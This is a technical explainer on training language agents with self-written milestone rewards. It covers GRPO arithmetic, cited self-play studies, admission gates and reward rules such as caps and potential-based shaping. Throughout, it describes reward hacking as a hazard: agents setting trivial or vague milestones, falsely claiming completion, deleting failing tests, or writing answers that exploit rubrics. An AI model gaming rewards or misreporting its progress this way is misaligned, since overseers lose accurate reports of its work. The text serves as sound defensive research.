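# Separating the proposer, the verifier and the policy when agents are rewarded for milestones they set themselves

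## Milestones, the three roles, and how a reward becomes self-serving

Reinforcement learning trains a model, usually called the policy, by trial and error. The model acts in an environment, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. Researchers now train language models this way as agents, which take dozens of actions in a row (clicking through a website, editing files, calling other programs) before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded.

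On long tasks, designers often add milestones, which are intermediate conditions the agent must meet to earn part of its reward. If the task is to build a working application, one milestone might be that the database accepts connections. Someone has to write the milestones, and someone has to decide when they are met. A language model can write milestones for any task it receives, so the easiest option is to give the agent both jobs. But the agent can then raise its reward without doing more of the work.

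### Why one reward at the end is too little

A common training method for such agents is GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimization. For each task the policy makes a group of attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. An attempt doesn't have to be good in any absolute sense. It has to beat the others in its group. And if every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

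That last case is common when the only reward comes at the end. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training with GRPO, the model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that take at most four steps, but only 53.5% of tasks that take more than seven. During training, fewer than 27% of attempts finished the task. Another 39 to 47% completed at least one sensible stage, such as picking up the right object, but then failed and received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

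The paper's conclusion that over 73% of the samples carry no learning signal is, strictly speaking, too strong, because a failed attempt gets a negative advantage if another attempt in its group succeeds. But that advantage is the same whether the failed attempt got most of the way to the goal or made no progress, and it penalises correct early steps for later mistakes. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another.

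Their remedy, BEACON, rewards the agent for reaching milestones. It detects them from changes in the simulator's state, such as an object being picked up or a heating step finishing. The reward is largest for the action that completed the milestone and shrinks by 5% for each step before it. BEACON also compares work towards a milestone only across attempts that reached it. Success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%.

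That is a large gain, but the researchers fixed BEACON's milestones in advance, and the simulator's state determines whether the agent has met them. The result therefore shows how much milestones help when the agent can neither choose nor certify them.

Intermediate rewards can backfire. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned reward both for collecting items and for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. The survey's general lesson is that each added reward component is one more thing for the policy to exploit. In the boat race, a designer added the exploitable component by oversight, but an agent that writes its own milestones can add one itself.

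### Proposer, verifier and policy

Milestone rewards involve three roles. The proposer writes the milestones or, in much of the related research, whole tasks. The verifier decides whether the agent has met them, and may be a program, a person or a language model, which is then called a judge. The policy does the work, and its weights change in response to the reward.

One network can fill all three roles under three different prompts, so a diagram with three boxes shows little about how separate the roles are. They can differ in at least six respects, and a system may separate them in only some of these.

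Weights are the most obvious thing the roles can share. Two roles may run on one network, on two copies that were later trained separately, or on unrelated models. Even unrelated models may have learned from much the same data and so may overlook the same errors. Context is the text a role is given when it answers. If a judge's context includes the agent's running commentary, it also includes the agent's arguments that the work is finished. A fresh prompt leaves these out. Evidence is separate from context, because a judge with a fresh prompt may still see only the agent's summary and not the log files or the running program.

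The roles can also be separated by whose reward goes up when the verifier approves. A proposer that isn't rewarded for approvals gets no training pressure towards milestones that are easy to approve. Finally, the roles can be separated by who can edit the check. A coding agent with write access to the test files can delete a failing test, however independent the verifier's weights and data are.

Rewarding the agent for milestones it sets itself makes the reward self-serving. The other five factors mostly affect how easily the agent can exploit this.

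### Three self-serving moves

An agent that is rewarded for reaching milestones it sets itself can inflate that reward in three ways. It can set trivial milestones that it would reach on almost any attempt, such as listing the files in a folder. It can set vague ones, such as "improve the structure of the login code", for which a lenient verifier will accept almost any evidence. Or it can set a good milestone and falsely claim to have reached it.

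Trivial milestones, false claims of completion and vague milestones need different defences. A trivial milestone really is complete when the agent says so, so even the strictest verifier will pass it. It can only be rejected when the proposer submits it. When the agent falsely claims to have completed a sound milestone, only a check on completion will help. Vague milestones are hard to catch at either point, because they sound reasonable when proposed and leave the verifier with no definite fact to check afterwards.

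None of this requires the model to intend anything. A model that writes milestones many times will write some easy ones by chance. Those will earn reward more often, so training will make them more frequent.

The nearest evidence on how readily language models write trivial or vague conditions comes from rubrics, the checklists that models write for grading other models' answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model writing a rubric to cut or give less weight to criteria that every reasonably good answer will soon satisfy. A final check looks for any remaining vague global criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) automates part of this. It drafts five candidate rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones, adds missing criteria, and then removes any criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy.

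*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes how to produce bad criteria on purpose. One method ties a criterion to a surface feature such as keywords, section headings or length, so that an answer can pass without meeting the real requirement. An equivalent milestone would be "write a migration guide with a section on security", which a heading and two sentences would satisfy.

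These design choices and instructions show that people who build rubrics expect such flaws, but they don't measure how often the flaws occur. Milestones are the harder case because an agent can gain by writing a weak milestone for itself, whereas a model that writes a weak rubric criterion normally gains nothing.

False claims have a more direct precedent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure demands it, then guess the answer without using the results. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that when an agent grades its own completion, its verdict is itself a reward it can game. The paper borrows a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a stand-in reward is unhackable only if raising it can never lower the true reward. Self-written milestones easily fail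 that test, because an agent that spends its steps on trivial milestones collects more milestone reward but has fewer steps left for the task.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has to migrate a service from one software framework to another. At the start of each attempt, it writes five milestones. It receives a reward of 0.1 for each milestone the verifier accepts and 1.0 for finishing the migration. The migration is difficult, and all four attempts in a group fail.

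Attempts A and B set real milestones, such as "the new service starts and answers a request" and "the login tests pass against the new database". A reaches three of its five and B reaches two. Attempts C and D set milestones like "read the documentation" and "create a new branch", and each reaches all five.

| Attempt | Milestones | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | real, 3 of 5 reached | 0.3 | −0.58 |
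| B | real, 2 of 5 reached | 0.2 | −1.35 |
| C | trivial, 5 of 5 reached | 0.5 | +0.96 |
| D | trivial, 5 of 5 reached | 0.5 | +0.96 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, which gives the advantages in the last column. The model wrote its milestones as part of the attempt, so the advantage applies to them as well as to the work. Training therefore makes milestones like C's and D's more likely and milestones like A's less likely, even though A got further with the migration than either C or D.

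Self-written milestones cause the model to learn the wrong thing from the four attempts, whereas without milestones all four would have earned zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

Making the milestone reward smaller would not limit the damage in this group. If each milestone added 0.01 instead of 0.1, the differences between rewards and their standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, so the advantages would stay the same (apart from the effect of ε, which is negligible here).

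A successful attempt does help. If A had met all five milestones and finished the migration, it would have earned 1.5. Its advantage would be about +1.68, while C and D would drop to −0.36. B, the honest failure, would still come last at −0.97. So the final reward can limit the benefit of trivial milestones when at least some attempts succeed. But designers add milestones where successes are rare, so this limit is mostly absent in those cases.

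The process ends with the model setting trivial milestones in every attempt. Every failed attempt then earns 0.5, so the advantages in a group of failures are all zero again. Such a group provides no learning signal, just as before milestones were introduced, but the model now has a habit of writing useless ones.

The other two moves produce the same numbers, since GRPO uses only the rewards. C and D could have set vague milestones that a lenient judge accepted, or set real milestones and falsely reported completing them. Either way, their rewards would still be 0.5.

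### Who fills the roles in existing systems

Four published systems resemble this set-up but assign the roles differently. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a Google DeepMind system that trains web-browsing agents on subgoals that another model writes. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba system that generates its own practice tasks. In the other two, a single model both sets problems and solves them. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to arithmetic, algebra and programming, and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reasoning about code.

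| System | Proposer | Verifier | Policy | What the proposer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Gemini-2.5-pro | Gemini-2.5-pro for subgoals, a separately trained model for the final goal | Gemma3-12B | nothing |
| AgentEvolver | Qwen-Plus | Qwen3-235B-A22B, with a reference solution | Qwen2.5, 7B or 14B | nothing |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | the policy | majority vote, or the proposer's own unit tests | mainly Qwen2.5-3B | 1 if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard |
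| Absolute Zero | the policy | a Python interpreter | one model, several sizes tested | more for harder tasks, 0 for trivial or unsolvable ones |
| Running example | the policy | a judge, or the agent's own report | the same model | 0.1 per accepted milestone |

Of the four, only MiRA rewards model-written milestones within a task. Gemini-2.5-pro writes a list of subgoals based on the task and the current web page, and later checks which ones the agent has completed. A second network learns from these checks to estimate progress as a score between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy receives the ordinary reward for success plus a bonus proportional to the change in that score. The bonus is negative when the score falls, so, ignoring discounting, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly making and undoing the same progress. The bonus wouldn't protect against trivial milestones, though, because the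 milestones determine what counts as progress.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues also tested how well the share of subgoals completed distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. It had an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Only 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task, even though a strong model wrote the subgoals and got no reward for writing easy ones. If an agent were rewarded for completing subgoals it wrote itself, those subgoals would presumably predict success less well.

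With MiRA, a Gemma model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that rise has little to do with milestones. The same model reached 30.9% after ordinary training on demonstrations and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, so MiRA adds about eight points. MiRA also uses a different update rule from GRPO, so the arithmetic of the worked example doesn't transfer to it exactly. But one of its safeguards would have mattered in that example. The progress score is trained only on attempts that eventually succeeded, so none of the four failed migrations would have contributed to it.

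AgentEvolver calls its method "self-questioning", but its experiments use a different Qwen model for each of the three roles. Qwen-Plus explores an environment, turns what it finds into tasks and extracts a reference solution for each. The system then runs the solutions and discards tasks whose solution fails. Training barely improved the agent when the judge graded its attempts with a naive prompt. The agent did better when the judge had explicit scoring rules, and adding the reference solutions brought it close to the results of training on human-written tasks. The judge is a separate model, far larger than the policy, so using separate weights evidently did little until the judge had something to compare the attempts with.

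In another result relevant to milestones, Zhai and colleagues used a separate model, Qwen-Max, to label each step of an attempt as good or bad, and combined these labels with the verdict on the outcome to form the training reward. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an agent trained with a heavy weight on the step labels reached 45% after 20 training steps, against 28% for training on outcomes alone. By the end of training, it had slipped to 43%, while outcome-only training reached 55% and lighter weights about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the agent overfitted to the labelling model's habits, though they didn't test this explanation separately. The pattern is what one would expect if the policy were learning to get good labels rather than to complete the tasks, even though it didn't write the labels itself.

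The two single-model systems differ mainly in what verifies the answers. For one type of task in *Absolute Zero*, the model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to obtain the correct output. The model then has to predict that output, which the shared weights can't corrupt because it comes from the interpreter.

Chen and colleagues have no such outside source for arithmetic and algebra, and they reward whichever answer most of the solver's attempts agree on. They decided against having the proposer supply answers too, because there is "no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's" when the two share weights. For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests along with the problem and earns its reward when the solver passes some of them but not all. If one test were wrong, a correct program would fail it and pass the other four,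 and the proposer would still earn its reward.

The method still raised accuracy from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 32% to 39% on programming problems. Both results are somewhat inflated because they use the best test score over 100 training steps. The paper also acknowledges that nothing inside the system will correct the model if it keeps agreeing with itself on a wrong answer.

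### Pay for hard tasks and pay for easy ones

It would be convenient to carry these results straight over to milestones. The trouble is that the incentive points the other way.

Let *p* be the probability that the policy succeeds at whatever the proposer sets. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − *p* when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing at either end, so the reward is highest for tasks the policy completes only occasionally. In the migration example, the expected reward for a milestone is 0.1 × *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1, where an Absolute Zero proposer would receive nothing. The main worry with self-written milestones is therefore that they become too easy, whereas self-play research has mostly had to stop proposers from setting impossible or ill-formed problems.

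Zhao and colleagues also keep the two rewards separate, even though they train one set of weights on both. A response written in the proposing role receives only the proposer's reward, and a response written in the solving role receives only the solver's. The migration agent, by contrast, writes the milestones and does the work in one attempt, and a single advantage is applied to both.

As of October 2026, no arXiv preprint appears to report a controlled experiment that rewards a policy for milestones it wrote itself and measures whether those milestones get easier or vaguer over training. The closest work is *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps and updates the milestones during training to match the agent's own efficient attempts. In a case study on deleting a note, fixed milestones gave rewards mostly for the first two stages and rarely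 after that, because the agent had drifted from the prescribed route. The updated milestones continued to give rewards across all four stages.

The paper counts this as a success, and with milestones drawn from efficient attempts it may well be one. But the migration agent would also reach milestones at a high and steady rate after it had learned to write trivial ones. Only the rate of finished tasks would distinguish the two cases.

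## Deciding which milestones may pay, and what the proposer earns

No check on completion can catch trivial milestones, so a designer must either add an admission gate, which decides whether a proposed milestone may earn reward at all, or admit the milestone but change the reward rule so that reaching easy milestones no longer helps the agent.

### Five conditions for admission

A gate can test a milestone only if the proposer submits a check with it, meaning a program that inspects the environment and returns a pass or a fail. The gate then applies five conditions in this order:

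1. The check runs to the end and returns a result.
2. It returns the same result when the gate runs it a second time.
3. It fails in the starting state, before the agent has done anything.
4. It fails after a full attempt by an agent that does nothing.
5. The milestone bears on the final goal.

The order matters because a fail in the starting state means little if the check gives random results. The idle agent is still needed after the test of the starting state because an environment can change while the agent does nothing. Background programs start and log files appear, and either can turn a fail into a pass.

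Suppose the agent that has to migrate a service to a new framework proposes the following five milestones.

| Milestone | Check submitted with it | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the structure of the login code | none | reject, because there is nothing to run |
| The login tests pass against the new database | run every test labelled "new database" | reject, because the check passes in the starting state |
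| The new service starts and answers a request | send a request to the service's address | reject, because the idle agent passes |
| Create a new branch | look for a second branch in the repository | reject, but only for irrelevance |
| Read the documentation | look in the command log for an opened documentation file | reject, but only for irrelevance |

The login tests and the working service are good milestones with faulty checks. The login check can pass before any work is done, because no test carries the label "new database" at the start and some test programs report success when they find no tests to run. The service check passes for the idle agent because the old service starts automatically and answers the request. Both checks are easy to fix. The first can require that all the existing login tests run, and the second can confirm which framework answered. The gate would then admit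 both milestones.

The two trivial milestones are more worrying. At the start, no new branch exists and nobody has opened the documentation, so both milestones genuinely meet the first four conditions. Only the relevance condition rules them out, and it is the one condition that no simple program can check. Past attempts can help a little. In MiRA, Wang, Gooding and colleagues measured how well completed subgoals predicted success, and a gate could apply the same test to individual milestones. "Create a new branch" would do poorly, since both successful and failed attempts create one.

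Running a check twice in the starting state also misses some unreliable tests. The login tests fail both times because the new database doesn't exist yet. If they would pass only half the time once it does, the gate won't detect this. The verifier therefore has to repeat the check when the agent claims the milestone. Repetition only measures consistency, though, and a perfectly repeatable test may still be a poor one.

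### What happens without a gate

The best evidence on gates comes from self-play, where one model both writes tasks and solves them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that applies only the first two conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with one prompt for the proposer, which wrote a Python program and an input, and another for the solver, which predicted what the program would print. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool if both runs finished and printed the same output. With the gate off, every proposal that the software could parse entered the pool.

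Pu and colleagues also varied whether the rewards were grounded, meaning based on something outside the model's own text (here the program's real output), or intrinsic, meaning based on the model's own outputs. The grounded solver earned 1 for predicting the real output. The intrinsic solver answered each task 16 times, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that agreed with it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight more attempts. Accuracy was measured against the real output for the grounded proposer and against the proposer's own claimed output for the intrinsic one.

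They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operators.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grounded | grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| grounded | intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| intrinsic | intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
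| intrinsic | grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| grounded | intrinsic | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| intrinsic | intrinsic | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| untrained model | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python the gate decided the outcome. Every run with it learned, and every run without it ended far below the untrained model.

The runs without a gate failed for two different reasons. An intrinsic solver gets its full reward when all 16 answers agree, whether or not they are right. All the advantages are then zero, so training does not correct a wrong answer that all 16 share. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward exceeded its true accuracy by nearly 1.0, which means its answers agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong.

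A grounded solver can't earn reward that way, but the proposer began to write programs whose output depends on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Predicting such an output is partly luck, so even a reward based on the real output teaches the solver little. Running the program twice catches many of these cases.

The small language has no ambiguous programs. Every expression that runs gives the same single integer every time, so a grounded solver doesn't need a gate to exclude them. This is why the two grounded solvers without a gate stayed near the untrained model's 0.53 instead of collapsing, though they didn't clearly learn either. Even the gains with the gate are modest, given a standard error of about 0.04 on the 150-problem test. The intrinsic solvers still collapsed in this language, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of their failure.

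Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the gate off and an intrinsic solver, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an intrinsic one. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-formed programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, so agreement rises faster than correctness. They didn't test this mechanism separately. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the paradox concerns only the speed of collapse in Python. It still suggests that better proposals won't prevent collapse when an agent verifies its own work.

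#### A gate that leaks

Because a real gate will make mistakes, Pu and colleagues let each task that failed the execution test into the pool with probability ε. Both roles had intrinsic rewards.

With ε at 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. Even then, a broader average over several benchmarks was 0.329, slightly above its value before training, so a designer who watched only that average would have thought the run was healthy.

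In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, while the strict run reached 0.674. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, though this may only be variation between training runs. Neither result is evidence that loosening the gate helps.

A strict gate can admit too few tasks to sustain learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled once the model had used up the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of tasks at the right difficulty. A similar shortage would affect a milestone agent less, because an attempt without admitted milestones can still earn the final reward.

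These experiments provide good evidence for running each check twice, but very little evidence about how to prevent trivial milestones. A program that prints the number 1 would pass the gate every time. Proposers were kept from writing such programs by a reward that rose with difficulty, whereas the migration agent has an incentive to propose easy milestones.

### Judging whether a milestone serves the goal

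A language model can judge relevance, and one self-play system shows how to build its score into the proposer's reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every proof. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes an easier one related to it. The solver tries the new theorem eight times. A third role, the Guide, scores how useful and how clear the new theorem is. The proposer then earns

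R = R_solve × R_guide

If the solver proves the new theorem in a share *s* of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − *s*. It drops to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

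and any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero. Because the two factors multiply, a theorem of ideal difficulty earns nothing if the Guide gives it zero.

The Guide starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the proposer and solver, so it may share some of the proposer's blind spots. Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples to answer in the right format, then froze its weights during self-play. It still prevented one clear kind of degeneration. Without it, the proposer drifted towards theorems that conclude "A or B or C", often with unrelated parts. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had such disjunctive conclusions, against less than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

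The Guide's effect on the number of theorems proved was much smaller. Bailey and colleagues estimated a long-run solve rate of 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorem seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the theorem and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A milestone proposer should likewise see the final goal, which adds almost no overhead.

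Much of the Guide's success also came from tuning by hand. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and added instructions to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they saw. A Guide for migration milestones would need the same tuning, and its instructions would have to penalise easy milestones explicitly.

Rewarding relevance also creates a loophole, because the proposer can simply copy the target task. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its task would push the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a reference task. In the Lean experiments, the proposer could see the reference theorem and learned to repeat it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept their share below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.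 The migration agent could exploit the same loophole by proposing "the migration is finished" as a milestone, which is fully relevant but useless as an intermediate step.

#### How often model-written criteria reward the wrong thing

A specific, relevant-sounding condition can still reward bad work. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when models write grading rubrics. Each of its 169 tasks requires a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing. One model writes a rubric for the task. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it alongside an honest answer. The attack succeeds if Opus 5's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and makes a forbidden claim. Opus 5 judges whether a claim is forbidden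 using a certificate that sets out what the documents do and don't allow.

One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and don't give this probability. A model-written rubric still gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of benefit. The attacking answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

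On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics from the best of eleven models and 26% of those from the worst. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, it exploited 36% of even the best model's rubrics. It exploited none of the 45 rubrics written directly from the certificates, partly because the same certificates defined which claims were forbidden. The other rates are rough. When Qin and colleagues changed only the model that looked for forbidden claims, keeping the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate ranged from 33% to 76%.

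More specific criteria were not safer. On the hard tasks, seven of the eleven models did no better with them than with a crude rubric that asked only for a decisive, well-cited answer. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can give an attacker a list of claims to make. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for all three models they tested, but the lowest rate was still 22%.

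The rubrics worked better when nobody was attacking them. In a small trial, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. Whenever at least one of the five was honest, the answer chosen using the rubric was honest. The flaws caused harm when an attacker searched for them. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well, although Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy. One remedy is to train the rubric writer against an attacker. A simpler one, at admission, is to derive milestones from a human-approved description of the finished work.

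### Easy milestones that offset a missed one

Even sound milestones can cause problems when their rewards are summed. If each adds 0.1 to the total, an agent can skip the hard one that matters and make up the loss with easier ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical rubrics. A judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. After training on this reward, Qwen3-4B's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria, which were never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

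The training criteria were then regrouped, with their wording unchanged, so that a group earned reward only if the answer met every criterion in it. The physician score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist did about as well as grouping, so the important change seems to be that no criterion earns reward alone. Neither method came close to the untrained model's 54.1.

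The same change is easy to work out for the migration. Suppose the agent creates a new branch with probability 0.99 and gets the login tests to pass with probability 0.2. Paid separately at 0.1 each, the two milestones bring in 0.119 on average, and the branch accounts for 83% of that. Now pay 0.2 only if the agent reaches both. If the two events are independent, the average reward is

0.2 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.040

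Raising the chance of passing the tests from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.01 under separate payment but about 0.02 under joint payment, because under joint payment the branch earns nothing unless the tests pass.

Grouping can't help if every milestone in the group is trivial, because the agent will reach them all. Large groups also bring back the problem that milestones were meant to solve. When the medical experiment put all its criteria into one group, every attempt received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of attempts, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

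### Limiting what milestones can earn

The remaining defence is the rule that sets the reward. In the earlier example, attempts A and B set real milestones, of which A reached three and B reached two, while C and D each reached five trivial ones. The table shows the rewards under three alternative rules, first if all four attempts failed, and then if all four finished the migration but A and B did so without reaching the milestones they had missed in the first case.

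| Rule | All fail (A, B, C, D) | All succeed (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per milestone | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Pay milestones only after verified success | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Cap the milestone total at 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Rewarding milestones only after verified success stops failed attempts from earning reward for trivial ones. It also removes the credit for partial progress, which was the reason for adding milestones. The incentive to set trivial milestones returns when every attempt succeeds, because adding 1.0 to all four rewards doesn't change the differences between them. GRPO therefore gives C and D the same +0.96 advantage they had in the group of failures.

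With a cap, A ties with C and D, but B still comes last. The cap is mainly useful against an agent that can choose how many milestones to write. Without it, twenty trivial milestones at 0.1 each would earn 2.0, twice the reward for finishing the migration. A cap below 1.0 guarantees that a successful attempt earns more than a failed one.

#### Paying the proposer when the policy fails

Rewarding the proposer only when the solver fails removes the reward for easy tasks. In *SAGE*, one copy of a model, the Setter, writes a problem and predicts its answer, and another copy tries to solve it. The Setter is rewarded only if its own answer is right and the other copy fails, so it also gains nothing from problems it can't solve itself. With models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose by up to 10% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Removing the opponent but still checking answers by running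 code cut the improvement by 40 to 70%, so verification alone doesn't explain the gains.

For milestones, the equivalent rule would reward the proposer for milestones that it can reach and the policy can't. The migration agent can't apply such a rule to itself within one attempt. If the policy earned *x* for a milestone and the proposer earned 1 − *x*, every attempt would receive a total reward of 1, so GRPO would give every attempt an advantage of zero. The proposer and the policy need separate responses with separate advantages, as in Absolute Zero.

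To arrange this, the proposer could write a single list for each task and use it for all four attempts. That would help even without opposed rewards. A trivial list would give all four attempts 0.5, so every advantage would be zero, while a real list would still separate attempts that got further from those that didn't. However, a shared list could penalise a good attempt that takes an unexpected route.

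Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails also has weaknesses. *J-Zero* (2026) bases its proposer's reward mainly on 1 minus the average score that a judge gives the solver, with further terms for variety and validity. If the judge wrongly fails good answers to some kind of task, the proposer can increase its reward by setting more tasks of that kind. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable proposer in this kind of game has several winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful, and that at least one of them also applies to Absolute Zero.

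Milestones should be moderately difficult, not as hard as possible. If the policy reaches a milestone with probability *p*, the variance of that pass-or-fail reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.5. A milestone therefore separates attempts best when half of them reach it. If almost none do, the reward stays nearly as sparse as it was without the milestone.

#### Potential-based shaping

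Potential-based shaping gives the agent reward for progress during the task and takes it back at the end. The designer first defines a potential Φ(s), a number that measures progress in state *s*. For the migration, it could be 0.1 times the number of milestones currently met. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential:

F_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over an attempt of *T* steps, without discounting, these terms add up to

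[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the attempt ends, Φ(s_T) = 0 and the total is −Φ(s_0).

Before the migration agent writes anything, it has no milestones and Φ(s_0) is zero. Attempt C then collects 0.1 five times and loses 0.5 at the end, for a total of zero. It would get the same total from twenty trivial milestones or from none, so self-written milestones can't raise the return.

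The guarantee holds only if the designer sets the final potential to zero and the agent cannot control the starting potential. If the final potential is not set to zero, C keeps its 0.5 and the original problem returns. For the starting potential, suppose the potential were −0.1 for each unmet milestone, measured just after the agent had written its list. Five unmet milestones would make Φ(s_0) equal to −0.5, and the agent would gain 0.5 just for writing them.

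In its usual form, however, GRPO learns nothing from milestones that it rewards in this way. All the attempts in a group begin in the same state, so shaping adds the same constant *c* = −Φ(s_0) to every total. The group's mean also rises by *c*, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so

A_i = (R_i + c − (μ + c)) / (σ + ε) = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

The four failed migrations all get zero again, exactly as they would without milestones.

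Comparing single steps doesn't automatically fix this. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO, which also compares steps where the agent saw the same thing. If the comparison counts everything the agent earns from that step onwards, the remaining shaping terms sum to −Φ(s_t). Attempts in the same state with the same milestone list share that value, so it cancels too. If each attempt has its own list, the values can differ, and an attempt that has already met more milestones is wrongly given a lower score.

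Some training software has the opposite fault. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines a version of GRPO that treats every step of every attempt as a separate sample, up to about 200 in a group, and scores each by its own reward, so the shaping terms never add up to a constant. In a group of failed attempts, these terms may be almost the only source of variation, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 standard deviations in either direction. With such software, a step that reached a trivial milestone could get a large positive advantage, while the offsetting deduction would apply only to the last step. A designer therefore has to check both the reward formula and how the software computes advantages.

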